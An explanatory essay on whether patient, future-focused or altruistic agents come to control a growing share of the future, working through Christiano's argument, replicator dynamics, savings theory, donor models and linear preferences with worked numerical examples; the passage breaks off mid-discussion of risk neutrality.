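# Do Agents with Good Values Gain Disproportionate Influence over the Future?

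## The claim and what its terms mean

Some writers on the long-run future claim that people who care strongly about distant outcomes will come to control a larger share of the world than they do now. These writers also think most such people want broadly good things, so they count this growth in influence as a reason to expect a good future.

Suppose two groups each own 100 units of wealth that earns 4% a year. The first group spends all its earnings on itself. The second spends half and reinvests half, because it wants to build something for later generations. After fifty years the first group still owns 100 units and the second owns about 269, which is 73% of the total. After a century the second group's share is about 88%. Forethought, a research organisation that studies long-run futures, calls this process "asymmetric growth" in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Through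 it, one set of values spreads without anyone persuading or coercing anyone else.

Now suppose the second group is saving to build temples in which everyone's grandchildren will have to worship. It grows just as fast, because its growth depends on how much its members save. Much of the disagreement about the claim comes from failing to separate this growth from how good the result is, which depends on what the members are saving for.

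### Influence and its baseline

Influence here means the share of resources and decisions that an agent or group controls, now or later. A person can control large decisions while owning little, as when an official on a modest salary decides how a government spends a billion. The definition includes later control because people who save give up influence this year to have more in another year. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Neil Crawford, 2024), a critique of the optimistic claim, treats a group's influence as its number of members multiplied by their average influence. If 2% of people each have three times as much influence as each of the rest, together they hold 6 parts out of 104, or just under 6%.

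Disproportionate influence can mean a share of influence larger than a group's starting share of people or larger than its starting share of wealth, and the choice between them matters a lot. Suppose a group with 1% of the people and 5% of the wealth controls 4% of all resources a century later. That is four times its starting share of people but a fifth less than its starting share of wealth. Any rich group has disproportionate influence relative to its share of people, even if its share of resources never grows, so a claim about growth needs to use the group's starting share of wealth or influence as the baseline.

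Comparing a group's final share with either baseline doesn't show whether that share is large. A group that goes from 0.01% to 1% of the world's resources has increased its share a hundredfold, but other people still control 99%.

### Four properties that come apart

Altruism, patience, linear preferences and good values are four different things, and a person can have any one of them without the other three. Writers on this subject often conflate them.

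An altruist gives real weight to the welfare of others, including strangers. Altruists can still be impatient, have limited ambitions, or be wrong about what is good for people. For example, a woman might spend her evenings and most of her salary trying to rescue the people of her town from music and dancing, because she sincerely but wrongly believes that both ruin lives. She cares about strangers, but she wants results this winter and will have no further ambitions once the dance halls have closed.

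Patience is a low rate of discounting outcomes merely because they come later. A future-focused agent, as the term is used here, is one that cares strongly about what happens far ahead, whether its aims are good or bad. A patient agent need not be future-focused. For example, a man who plans for his comfort at ninety as carefully as for his comfort next week is patient, but if he cares only about himself, his concern stops at his death and he is not future-focused.

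Someone has linear preferences if twice the resources are worth twice as much to them, without limit. Most desires for comfort are not linear, because a tenth house adds little when you already have nine. But Forethought gives examples of self-interested desires that might be linear, such as wanting more and more shrines to oneself, or wanting to own galaxies as collector's items. A king who wants two thousand statues of himself twice as much as one thousand, and wants them this year, has linear preferences but none of the other traits on the list.

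Good values are values that aim at what is good overall, as judged from a stated standpoint. A person with good values can still fail at everything. Forethought draws on a philosophical distinction between people who want a particular thing they think best, such as relief for the poor, and people who want whatever is best, which philosophers call *de dicto* motivation. If they learned that something else was better, the first group would go on wanting the same thing, while the second would change course. Aiming at what is good overall is closer to the second attitude.

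Someone who lacks the remaining properties can have good values only by an unusual standpoint. Suppose that wild nature matters for its own sake, that nearer years count for more than later ones, and that one intact forest is enough. A ranger who reaches this view after thinking hard about what is best, and who guards her forest, has good values by that standpoint, though she gives no weight to anyone's welfare and wouldn't value a second forest. The standpoint is not absurd, since Forethought allows that nature might have value without being good for anyone, and that it might be right to discount the future.

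By contrast, people who think a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good tend to see all four properties together in others who share that view. That is probably why the debate doesn't distinguish between them. But an agent's patience or appetite for resources doesn't imply that it has good values.

### Christiano's argument in premises

The best-known version of the claim comes from Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, a post that the computer scientist published on his blog Rational Altruist. He was answering a common worry, that competition will strip away empathy and leave only self-interest. He replied that natural selection does not reward selfishness as such. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both have reason to survive, gather resources and guard against rivals, and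 only later to spend on their different ends. (A strong form of this idea, the strategy-stealing assumption, holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's way of gaining power, and so keep their share.)

Christiano thought that selection rewards patience, and he called the resulting shift toward people who care about the long run "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future." He gave three examples. Patient investors end up with more wealth than impatient ones. People who care about the future may have more children to shape it. People who care what government looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it instead of to win today.

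Crawford reconstructs the argument in three premises and a conclusion. In plain words they are:

1. People who care most strongly about the future will have disproportionate influence over it.
2. The values of those people are, on the whole, good enough.
3. If people who care about the future have disproportionate influence over it, and their values are good enough, then the future will be good.

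These premises imply that the future will probably be good. "Good" means good by the values of whoever is judging, whether that is Christiano in his own post or a reader deciding whether to accept the argument.

The premise about influence assumes that each generation makes the next and guides it by its own values. Much of Christiano's post contrasts altruists with egoists. Crawford instead contrasts people who care about the long term with people who do not, because the premise would be far less plausible if it were about altruists. Christiano also wrote about values, and one person can hold both long-range and short-range ones, so selection might work on the part of someone's money that they set aside for distant purposes. Crawford sorts whole people into groups, which is easier to model, and he thinks this simplification makes no important difference.

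On the premise about values, Christiano asked what would remain of people's preferences if their near-term concerns were removed. He expected the remainder to resemble the moral views that people state in public, with plenty of disagreement but also a willingness to reflect and a sense of fairness. He guessed that, by the standard of his own values, a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be worse than those values by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not by a factor of 1,000. His evidence was limited, and he admitted that he drew it mostly from academics and intellectuals. However, selection for patience does not screen out fanatics, future-focused agents who are certain of a harmful or badly mistaken ideal and ready to override others for it.

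Disproportionate influence does not guarantee a good future, because a disproportionate share can still be small. Christiano linked the two with a separate claim, that deliberate attempts to make the world good produce far more value than self-interest does. Self-interested people have little reason to create large happy populations, or to make sure that the beings who come after them enjoy their lives. He therefore thought altruistic preferences would account for most of the value in the world even if altruists controlled 1% of the resources. If ordinary self-interest already produces most of what is good in life, altruists would need to control much more than 1% for this to be true.

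The argument also has background conditions, which neither the premises nor the conclusion mention:

- **Enough time.** Selection works through small differences that add up over long periods. Forethought points out that if people make the major decisions soon, and those decisions then persist, patient values may not have time to win out. An event after which the distribution of control or values can hardly change is known as lock-in.
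- **Secure holdings.** Savings help only those who keep them. If a rival can seize the patient group's wealth, or kill its members, then growth in peacetime counts for little.
- **Values passed on intact.** Christiano himself stressed this one. Children are very imperfect copies of their parents' values, and a foundation that wants to outlive its founder has to hire from the same pool of people as everyone else, so its aims move back toward the average. This value drift was one of his two explanations for why history does not plainly show patient people taking over. The other was that animals and humans act mostly on short-range drives and seldom plan backward from a distant goal. He thought that both obstacles could shrink if people learned to build organisations or machines that plan ahead and keep their aims.

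One can accept only the premise about influence, as the economist Robin Hanson does in *Long Views Are Coming*. He argues that competition among organisms, genes and cultures has so far produced almost entirely short-term behaviour. Human farmers learned to plan about a year ahead, and modern organisations plan a few years ahead. He expects that continued competition will eventually select for units that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these units will dominate. He welcomes this because the future will no longer be neglected. But he does not claim that the winners will have good values, and he says they may fight over which direction to take.

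### The replicator equation

Crawford gives the premise about influence a mathematical form with the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory. In words, a group's share of the total grows when the group's growth rate is above the average for the whole population, shrinks when it is below, and stays put when the two are equal. In symbols:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is group i's share, fᵢ is its growth rate (Crawford's "propagation rate"), and f̄ is the average growth rate across all groups, weighted by their shares. The shares can be of people, or of influence if each person is counted in proportion to their influence. Crawford grants that the growth rate is very hard to estimate when the shares are of influence.

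With only two groups the equation gets simpler. Let x be the share of the future-focused group and s the amount by which its growth rate exceeds that of everyone else. Then:

dx/dt = s · x · (1 − x)

The odds, x/(1 − x), are the size of the group relative to the rest, and they grow exponentially at rate s. The time the group takes to go from one share to another is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final odds to the initial odds, divided by s.

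Suppose the group starts with 1% of the total and its growth rate is 0.1 higher per period. It reaches 5% after about 16.5 periods, because its odds must rise from 1/99 to 1/19, a factor of about 5.2, and ln(5.2)/0.1 is about 16.5. It needs 24 periods to reach 10%, 46 to reach half, and 92 to reach 99%. Crawford says the group reaches 5% after 7 periods, but his equation gives only about 2%. His faster example is consistent with the equation. With a growth-rate difference of 0.5, the group passes 10% within 5 periods and reaches 60% after 10.

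The length of a period is unspecified, but it greatly affects how long the group takes to reach half of the total. With an advantage of 0.1 per period, that takes 46 years if a period is one year, and about 1,150 years if it is a generation of 25 years.

If lock-in comes after 20 periods, it leaves the group with about 7%. To model value drift, suppose that in each period a fraction d of the group's holdings passes to people who do not share its aims. The group then grows from a small start only if its advantage s is larger than d, and its share settles at 1 − d/s. If s is 0.1, the share levels off at 80% when d is 0.02, but a small group does not grow at all when d is 0.1.

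Crawford also offers a proof that the future-focused group's share must approach 100% if it always grows faster than its rivals. The proof needs a slightly stronger assumption, that the growth advantage does not shrink toward zero. If the advantage starts at 0.1 and halves every 10 periods, the group always grows faster, but its share never gets much above 4%. Christiano's argument therefore requires a lasting advantage, and it is an open question whether patience provides one when many people are patient.

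By the same formula, a group with a handicap loses share over time. A group that holds half the total and grows more slowly than the rest by 0.01 per period still has 47.5% after 10 periods, but less than 1% after 500. In a second essay, *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson observes that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can expect to survive the year but not several decades. He complains that people who say they care about the long term spend their time debating what they want and very little of it on how they would compete.

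The equation converts a difference in growth rates into a future share. Any reason to expect good or patient people to grow faster than others has to come from elsewhere. The result for two groups also does not automatically hold for three, as Crawford shows by adding fanatics who grow faster still.

### Survival or values

Christiano expected altruism to win out anyway, so he cared more about avoiding disruption to the future than about changing what people value, though he still thought it worthwhile to help altruism spread faster. Crawford likewise thinks it becomes relatively more important to ensure humanity survives if we should expect the future to be good, and to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale if we should not.

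In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to compare preventing extinction with improving values. He treats the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. The benefit of an action is the area between the old curve and the new one. Avoiding extinction makes the curve longer, and better values make it higher.

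Forethought, for illustration, puts the chance of survival at 80% and the value of the future, given survival, at 10% of the best possible. The expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the expected value, while raising the value given survival by one point adds 0.8, eight times as much. If the value given survival were 90% instead, the two gains would be nearly equal, at 0.9 and 0.8 points. If it were negative, raising the chance of survival would lower the expected value. This calculation leaves out how hard it is to gain a point of either kind.

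Christiano's estimate is hard to reconcile with his conclusion here. By his estimate, a future run on values ten times worse than his own would be about 10% as good as one run on his own values. That leaves much more to gain from improving values than from improving the odds of survival. To prefer working on survival, he would have to think that values are at least eight times harder to change than the odds of survival.

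## Saving and waiting: why patient agents may end up with more

Standard savings theory explains why patient people's wealth might grow faster than other people's. It can also be used to calculate how much faster, and therefore how long a patient minority would take to own half of all wealth and how large a yearly loss would prevent this.

### How patience turns into wealth

Someone who lives off her savings has to decide each year how much to spend and how much to leave invested. Three numbers affect her choice. The return, r, is the rate her savings earn in a year. The discount rate, d, is how much less she cares about a benefit because it comes a year later. The curvature, θ, is how quickly extra spending becomes less valuable to her as she spends more. If θ is 1, doubling her spending halves the value to her of one more unit, and if θ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

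Her plan is as good as it can be when she couldn't gain by moving a unit of spending from one year to another. If she waits a year, a unit grows by r, but she cares about the proceeds less by d. Waiting therefore pays at first if r is larger than d. But it also makes her richer later, and the richer she is, the less an extra unit is worth to her. She should stop shifting money forward once the worth of an extra unit falls by r − d from each year to the next. A 1% rise in spending lowers that worth by θ%, so her spending should grow each year by

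(r − d)/θ

As long as the three numbers stay the same, she spends a constant fraction of her wealth, and her wealth grows at this rate too.

Suppose the return is 5% and θ is 1, so that the fraction of wealth a person spends each year equals their discount rate. A woman with a discount rate of 1% spends 1% of her wealth a year and gets richer by 4%. Her neighbour, whose discount rate is 3%, spends 3% and gets richer by 2%. The ratio of her wealth to his grows at the difference between their discount rates, divided by θ, which is 2% a year here. This rate doesn't depend on the return, because both of them earn the same one, so a slump that hits them equally leaves it unchanged.

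If people like her start with 1% of all wealth and people like her neighbour own the rest, the odds formula gives ln(99)/0.02, or about 230 years, until the two groups own equal amounts. If θ is 2 for everyone, the difference in growth rates shrinks to 1 percentage point and the wait doubles to about 460 years.

Investment skill matters as much as patience. A saver who gains a 2-point edge from patience loses all of it by earning 3% while everyone else earns 5%. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) repeats Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned better returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Piketty attributed this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and choose from more investments. If he is right, a patient minority made up of many small savers starts at a disadvantage that one large foundation with the same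 total wealth might avoid.

### Where the process ends

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) considered how differences in patience would affect a whole society. He imagined families that live forever, each with its own constant discount rate. He assumed that some finite income gives a family everything it could want, which he called bliss, and that nobody can live on less than a certain minimum. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate keeps raising its spending until it reaches bliss. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate keeps cutting its spending. It sells what it owns and then borrows, until it has just enough to live on after paying the interest. In equilibrium there are two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level."

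Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 families are thrifty and each receives an income of 50, enough for bliss, while the other 90 each receive a subsistence income of 1. The thrifty families then receive 500 of the total 590, or 85% of all income.

Ramsey also considered people who take no interest in their heirs. Each of them starts working life with nothing and spends all his savings on an annuity. The patient ones still save more than the impatient ones, but their fortunes disappear when they die. As a class, patient people then own a constant amount of capital instead of a growing share. Their share grows only if they also care about what happens after they die and their money reaches someone who goes on saving it.

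Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of Ramsey's conjecture for households that also earn wages. As capital accumulates, each additional unit earns less. The most patient household keeps saving until the return falls to its discount rate. Every other household has a higher discount rate, so at that return they all spend down the capital they own, and the most patient household ends up holding all of it.

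Becker's other households are much better off than Ramsey's improvident families because Becker did not let anyone borrow against future wages. Their wealth falls to zero but no further, and they still live on their wages. Modern law is closer to Becker's rule than to Ramsey's, since a debtor can go bankrupt and lenders cannot claim her grandchildren's wages. Becker also assumed that discount rates never change. If people became less patient as they got richer, the leading household would stop saving earlier, and others could keep some capital.

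A household that owns all the capital still controls only part of society's resources. Suppose 100 households each earn 7 in wages, and capital earns 300 in total. The household that owns all the capital receives 307 out of 1,000, or about 31% of all income. The other 99 share the remaining 69%, and they presumably still have their votes. Capital's 30% share in this example is realistic. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share of income in rich countries has historically been between 20% and 40%.

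Becker's result describes where an economy ends up, which depends only on who is the most patient, however small the margin. Getting there can take a very long time. If one household discounts at 1% and another at 1.1%, the second eventually owns nothing. But if they start with equal wealth and θ is 1, the growth formula implies that the first needs about 4,600 years to own 99% of their joint wealth. Ramsey thought that even in a society where everyone has the same discount rate, saving might take centuries to reach equilibrium.

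Who ends up with the wealth also depends on other assumptions. The economist Takashi Hayashi points out that if the interest rate never falls, the wealth of every household patient enough to save at that rate can grow without limit, so there can be many winners. There is a single winner only if accumulation pushes the rate down. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add newcomers who arrive with no wealth and whom existing households leave out of their plans. Depending on the circumstances, the most patient people own all the capital or less patient people keep some too. The second outcome makes sense because newcomers spread the existing capital over more workers, which can keep the return high enough for moderately patient people to go on saving.

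Wealth today is nowhere near as concentrated as in Becker's end state, where everyone except the most patient owns nothing. Only about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. One reason is that many large fortunes come from founding a company rather than from generations of saving. Wars and spendthrift heirs also break up old fortunes before they can compound for long.

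The ratio between patient and impatient fortunes keeps growing even if returns fall as patient people accumulate capital, because returns fall for everyone who owns capital. The common objection that returns will fall is therefore weaker than it seems, though lower returns do limit how much income that capital brings in. In Trammell and Patel's example, a third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so more capital means a lower return on each unit and higher pay for workers. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour in the American economy. They conclude that, in the past, inequality that came from saving alone corrected itself.

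They expect this correction to end if machines can do all the work. Capital would then keep earning without workers, its share of income would rise toward 100%, and almost everything would eventually belong to whichever of today's rich, or their heirs, save the most and invest for the long run. A heavy enough tax on large fortunes could prevent this, as could the owners giving most of their money away.

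### Patience and wealth in Denmark

The best test of the first step of the argument comes from Denmark. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) measured the patience of a large sample of middle-aged people in experiments with real money at stake. They then looked up the same people's wealth in Danish administrative records, which are much more reliable than self-reports. More patient people ranked higher in the wealth distribution. The link was large, was stable over time and appeared among rich and poor alike.

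The link between patience and wealth remained large after Epper and colleagues controlled for education, school grades, income over time, earlier wealth, parents' wealth, access to credit and attitudes to risk. This suggests that saving itself explains much of it. The University of Copenhagen's *Patient people are wealthier* adds that the link also appears when patience is measured with a survey people answered at the age of twenty, three decades earlier. Having money in the bank may make people more willing to wait for more, but wealth changing people's attitudes in middle age can't easily explain the whole pattern.

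All of this supports the rule that patient people save more, from which Epper and colleagues derived their prediction. It doesn't show that fortunes keep compounding for centuries. Ramsey's savers without heirs would also be richest in middle age, before spending everything in retirement, so the Danish data fit both of his stories. Telling them apart would require following families over several generations to see whether children inherit their parents' patience along with their money.

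### Altruists who give now

Christiano's argument works only if the patient savers are altruists, or at least care about the distant future. Forethought argues that people with more impartial views are likely to save more, because invested money can eventually help more people. But giving to people who need help today reduces a fortune just as spending on oneself does. If the woman with a 1% discount rate also gives 2% of her wealth a year to people who are hungry now, her wealth grows at 2%, the same rate as her neighbour's.

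A perfectly patient person can still have a good reason to give now. She may think that a life saved next century matters exactly as much as a life saved today, which makes her discount rate for lateness alone zero. But she may also expect people next century to be richer and to need her money less.

The Oxford economist Philip Trammell had a question added to a survey of philanthropists and small donors in the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. The question was about how much less, if at all, they value benefits simply because they come later. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) reports that 44% of the 377 people who answered gave no less weight to later benefits. More than half therefore discounted them to some degree, and 10% did so by 5% a year or more. These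 figures provide little evidence about whether altruists in general are unusually patient, because there is no comparison group of ordinary people and many members of this movement have spent a lot of time thinking about the far future.

If altruists were better at accumulating wealth, rich people might be more generous. Forethought finds very little correlation between people's wealth and the share of it they give to charity, and suspects that the correlation may be negative within rich countries. However, an altruist who is saving to give later also looks stingy in these figures.

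Trammell has worked out when it makes sense for an altruist to wait to spend. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) starts from the fact that a donor is rarely the only funder of a cause. If other donors are less patient, she has to consider how her spending affects theirs. In a later paper, he studies two donors who want the same thing, such as clean water, and differ only in their discount rates. Each has a fixed budget and decides how quickly to spend it.

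In the simplest equilibrium, an impatient donor and a patient donor take turns funding a cause. The impatient donor pays for everything until her money runs out, and the patient donor starts only then. Even a tiny difference in discount rates produces this split. The patient donor waits because the cause is already getting more money now than he thinks it should, so another unit does more good later. The impatient donor spends faster because she knows he will pay later.

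Suppose the donors start with equal budgets, their discount rates are 1% and 3%, and θ is 1. By Trammell's formulas, the impatient donor's money lasts about 31 years, or 46 if both donors must fix their plans at the start without seeing each other's. If the patient donor instead starts with only 1% of their joint budget, he waits about 168 years before spending, and at a return of 5% his money grows more than four-thousand-fold. He then controls all the money for the cause. This is an extreme case of disproportionate influence, and it depends on nobody touching the fund for 168 years.

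The impatient donor spends faster when she expects the patient donor to take over the funding later, which partly offsets his saving. He can end up controlling all of the later spending while having increased it by less than he saved. Trammell also shows that the game has many other equilibria, including some that both donors prefer to this one.

A perfectly patient donor, whose discount rate is zero, has no best plan if θ is 1. However little she spends each year, spending less would be better, yet never spending anything is the worst plan of all. If θ is 2 and her return is 5%, she does have a best plan, which is to spend 2.5% of her wealth a year. In both cases, she has little effect on the world while she waits.

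Many American donors hold money back. Trammell reports that donor-advised funds, accounts where people set aside money for later charitable gifts, held almost $150 billion by about 2020. Contributions to them had grown much faster than charitable giving as a whole, and payouts had not kept pace. He shows that this could be rational behaviour by patient donors, but the same pattern would appear if people took the tax deduction and never got round to choosing a charity.

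Critics suspected tax avoidance, and in 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill that would have forced these funds to pay out sooner. Trammell's model implies that such a rule would hurt patient donors far more than it seems to. With a θ of 1, his formula implies that a household that discounts at 1% and spends only on itself would give up about 59% of its wealth to avoid having to spend as fast as a household that discounts at 3%. A small patient donor among impatient ones would give up nearly his entire budget, because the rule makes him spend while the cause has plenty of money and leaves him with little for the time when nobody else will fund it.

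### Taxes, seizure and drift

The growth formula assumes that savers keep what they save. If a tax or seizure takes a fraction c of the patient group's wealth every year and leaves everyone else alone, it works like a lower return, and the group's edge becomes the gap in discount rates minus c, all divided by θ. A tax at the same rate on everyone cancels out of the comparison. With a gap of 2 points and a start at 1% of all wealth, the results are:

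| θ | Yearly loss | Yearly edge | Years until the group owns half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2 points | 230 |
| 1 | 1 point | 1 point | 460 |
| 1 | 2 points | none | never |
| 2 | none | 1 point | 460 |
| 2 | 1 point | 0.5 points | 919 |

A yearly loss as large as the gap in discount rates removes the patient group's advantage for any value of θ. The table also assumes that the lost wealth disappears, as when a king spends it on a war. Under that assumption, a yearly loss of 1 point doubles the wait when θ is 1. If the wealth passes to the other group instead, the patient group's share rises slowly toward 50% but never exceeds it.

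Losses can be sudden. Rulers may leave church lands alone for two centuries and then seize them all. A fund with a 1% chance each year of losing everything has only about a 10% chance of lasting 230 years. Of twenty such funds in different countries, one or two would probably survive, so a group that spreads its wealth can treat the risk as a steady loss, while a single foundation can't.

A fund can also keep all its money but gradually stop serving its founder's aims. If value drift diverts 1% of the money still serving those aims each year, about 10% is left for them after 230 years. The founder's cause loses the same influence whether a government takes the money or the trustees gradually come to use it for something else.

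In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson says that someone whose five-year plan fails may lose her job, while someone who writes a fifty-year plan can have a long and comfortable career before anyone finds out that it was wrong. He thinks this is why most long-term plans are poor, and he suggests using prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, to hold planners to account. He sees a deeper obstacle in the fact that the people in charge of organisations keep acting on short-term views. If nothing changes that, he would consider releasing some organisations from tight human control and letting competition select the ones that plan furthest ahead. As a model he mentions evolutionary finance, which studies what investment funds would look like if they could reinvest everything and the fastest-growing ones took over.

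Such a fund might lose very little to drift. But competition would select for skill at growing its own assets, and its founder's concern for other people need not survive. Hanson admits that he hesitates to create powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of the people then alive, but he fears that otherwise everyone will go on neglecting the future. This does little for Christiano's argument, because it secures the growth of patient wealth by giving up control over what the wealth is for.

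### Having more children

Christiano and Forethought both mention that people who care about the future can also increase their share of it by having more children. Suppose that future-focused couples have three children each, everyone else has two, and all children keep their parents' values. The ratio of the first group to the second grows by 50% each generation. A group that starts at 1% of the population would take a little over 11 generations to reach half, or about 340 years if a generation lasts 30.

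This advantage is easily lost. If one in three of the group's children rejects its values, each couple leaves two successors, the same as everyone else.

Children also cost money that could have been compounding. If a patient couple has to spend 2% of its wealth each year instead of 1% to raise a larger family, it loses half of its 2-point edge in wealth growth. Three children who each inherit a third of a fortune also own no more together than two who each inherit half. Extra children do add votes and wages, however. In the example of the 100 households, wages were 70% of all income, and the patient household could not have increased its small share of them by saving, but it could have by having more children. If machines took over all work, extra children would add only votes.

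Family size also depends heavily on what everyone else is doing. Forethought notes that American women began averaging fewer than four children each in the late nineteenth century, and that if they never had, the country would now have more than a billion people. A change that large outweighs the one-child difference in the example, and would be hard to attribute to people caring less about the distant future. A group that wants to gain an advantage through fertility has to resist the norms of the society around it for generations and still persuade its children to stay.

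### How much time there is

Lock-in could come well before the 230 years are up. If it came after 50 years, the patient group in the wealth example would have gone from 1% to 2.7% of all wealth, and if it came after 100 years, to about 7%. Christiano had a thousand years in mind, which is long enough for even a 1-point edge to take a group from 1% to more than 99%. So a reader who expects the decisive events within a century should give the argument much less weight than one who expects the contest to stay open for a thousand years.

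The starting share also matters. A group that already owns 20% of all wealth would own about 40% after 50 years with the same 2-point edge. The result therefore depends heavily on whether we count only the few people who save for distant generations or everyone who saves for grandchildren they haven't met.

Some kinds of lock-in would help patient savers. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could make the world more stable and give people more control over the wealth they leave behind. Wars and wasteful heirs might then stop breaking up fortunes, and without wages to offset them, lasting differences in saving would keep widening the gap between the rich and everyone else. This kind of lock-in protects property and lets savers keep competing. But if an early government or treaty permanently fixed what people may do with their resources, patient savers could no longer use their wealth to change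 the outcome, even if they still grew richer than everyone else.

In the "Long views win" passage of their Forethought essay, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse grant that free choices about saving and children might select for altruistic values in the long run. But they don't take this as a reason to expect that most people will come to aim at what is good overall. They have doubts about how long the selection would take, and they point out that a person can refuse to discount the future for purely selfish reasons or in the service of a misguided ideology. They add that people who don't discount might gain control of the future much faster by trading with people who do. Someone who wants things now will give up a large claim on the distant future for a small payment today, and such a trade doesn't require centuries of compounding.

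## Goals that always call for more resources: effects on spending and risk

The savings calculations so far used the same θ, the rate at which extra spending loses its value, for everyone. But extra spending loses its value faster for some goals than for others. A man who wants a comfortable house will eventually have one, while a woman who wants to cure the sick can keep paying for treatment until nobody is ill. This difference affects what she spends her money on as she gets richer and how much she should be willing to gamble to get richer still.

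### How wealth changes what people buy

An example in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay on how future people might pay for things they all value, can be simplified to two goods. Suppose a woman divides her money between comforts and a cause. The value she gets from comforts is the square root of the dollars she spends on them, so spending four times as much gives her only twice the value. Each dollar she gives to the cause is worth 0.025 to her, however much she has already given.

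She does best by putting each dollar where it adds more. If she has already spent x dollars on comforts, another dollar spent on them adds about 1/(2√x). That is 0.05 when she has spent $100 and 0.025 when she has spent $400, at which point a dollar given to the cause adds just as much. She therefore spends her first $400 on comforts and gives the rest to the cause. With $300 she gives nothing, with $500 she gives 20%, with $10,000 she gives 96%, and with a million she gives 99.96%. She appears more generous when she is richer, even though her values are the same throughout.

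If she cared a tenth as much about the cause, she would spend her first $40,000 on comforts, a hundred times as much as before. But she would still give away 96% of a million dollars.

This can happen even if the cause's value isn't linear in what she gives. Suppose comforts are worth ln(x) to her and the cause is worth 0.02√g, where x is what she spends on comforts and g is what she gives. Both have diminishing returns, but the cause's returns diminish more slowly. She does best by giving x²/10,000, which is 9% of her budget when she spends $1,000 on comforts, half when she spends $10,000, and 91% when she spends $100,000.

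If most people want some impartial good at least a little, and their desire for it satiates more slowly than their other desires, then resources will shift toward it as they get richer. This doesn't require anyone to change their mind or any group to outgrow another. The shift happens as fast as people get rich, so it could be much quicker than the centuries of compounding that patient savers need.

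### Whose preferences are linear

The usual case for linear altruism is that helping ten people is about ten times as good as helping one, whereas ten times as much money won't make you ten times happier. *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), a blog post critical of the idea, quotes this argument from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Forethought adds two arguments. The first comes from a theorem in population ethics. If a view satisfies certain standard axioms and lets you judge a good deed today without knowing how many happy people live in distant galaxies or lived in the past, then on that view value rises in proportion to the number of people at a given level of wellbeing. The second is that even if value levels off as good things accumulate, one person adds so little to the total that the value of their contribution is nearly proportional to its size.

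Returns to spending on a particular cause can diminish much sooner. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, points out that a new project's first few employees may be far better qualified than anyone it could hire later, so extra money quickly becomes less useful. A donor can partly avoid this problem by moving on to the next-best cause, or by taking time to think of other good uses for the money before spending it.

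But selfish preferences can also be linear, like the earlier ones for shrines and galaxies. Forethought adds that someone might want ever more years of bliss, or ever more blissful copies of himself. People who compete for status may never have enough either. If two rivals each want more galaxy-sized artworks than the other, they can use up any amount of resources without either getting ahead.

A weak linear preference for the good has no effect on a person's spending when they also have a stronger linear preference for something else. In Forethought's full example, 10 billion people have $10,000 each. They value comforts as the woman above does, and a dollar spent on simulations of themselves is worth 0.025 to them. They also value a good that everyone shares, but 5 billion times less than the simulations. Acting alone, each of them spends $400 on comforts, $9,600 on simulations and nothing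 on the shared good. Only a deal among them could get them to fund the shared good, because even if they were all a million times richer, the simulations would still be worth more to them per dollar.

The same is true of ideologies. A movement that wants to build shrines on every available planet will always have a use for more money, whether or not its doctrine is true.

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, then about one in 100 of those with linear preferences is. That is a large gain for altruists, but the other 99% would still be collectors, egoists and ideologues. The ratio could shrink, because great wealth might lead people to discover linear desires they never had the money to notice.

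MacAskill and Moorhouse also check the theory against how much billionaires give now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% real return, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes. They give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of that. If the value they get from their own comforts levelled off at $40,000, or even at $40 million, and they had any linear altruistic preference, the theory predicts that they would give away far more.

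Forethought treats the figure as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not raise the fraction that people spend on altruism. The evidence does seem weak, since billionaires who are saving to give later also look stingy by this measure. But the figure counts against the idea that people become mostly altruistic once they are merely very rich. Forethought adds that better technology will give the rich more ways to spend money on themselves.

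Another explanation would be worse for the theory. People who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give much more. Forethought infers that they may set aside a fixed fraction for moral purposes, whatever it buys. This would make sense if each person's selfish and moral parts had struck a bargain over the budget, and both parts' wants levelled off in the same way. Someone like this who gives 6% of a small income would also give 6% of an enormous one, so growing wealth would leave altruism's share of resources unchanged.

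### Staking everything, or a fifth

Someone whose preferences are linear in money is risk-neutral, meaning that she judges a bet only by its expected value, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. She accepts any bet with a positive expected gain, however likely it is to ruin her.

Suppose she can bet at even money on an event that happens 60% of the time. Each unit she stakes returns 1.2 units on average, so she stakes everything every round. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times what she started with. But she has only a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of winning all ten rounds, which would leave her with 1,024 times her starting wealth. Otherwise she has nothing. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, endorsed this sort of gambling, according to *Risk neutrality in EA*.

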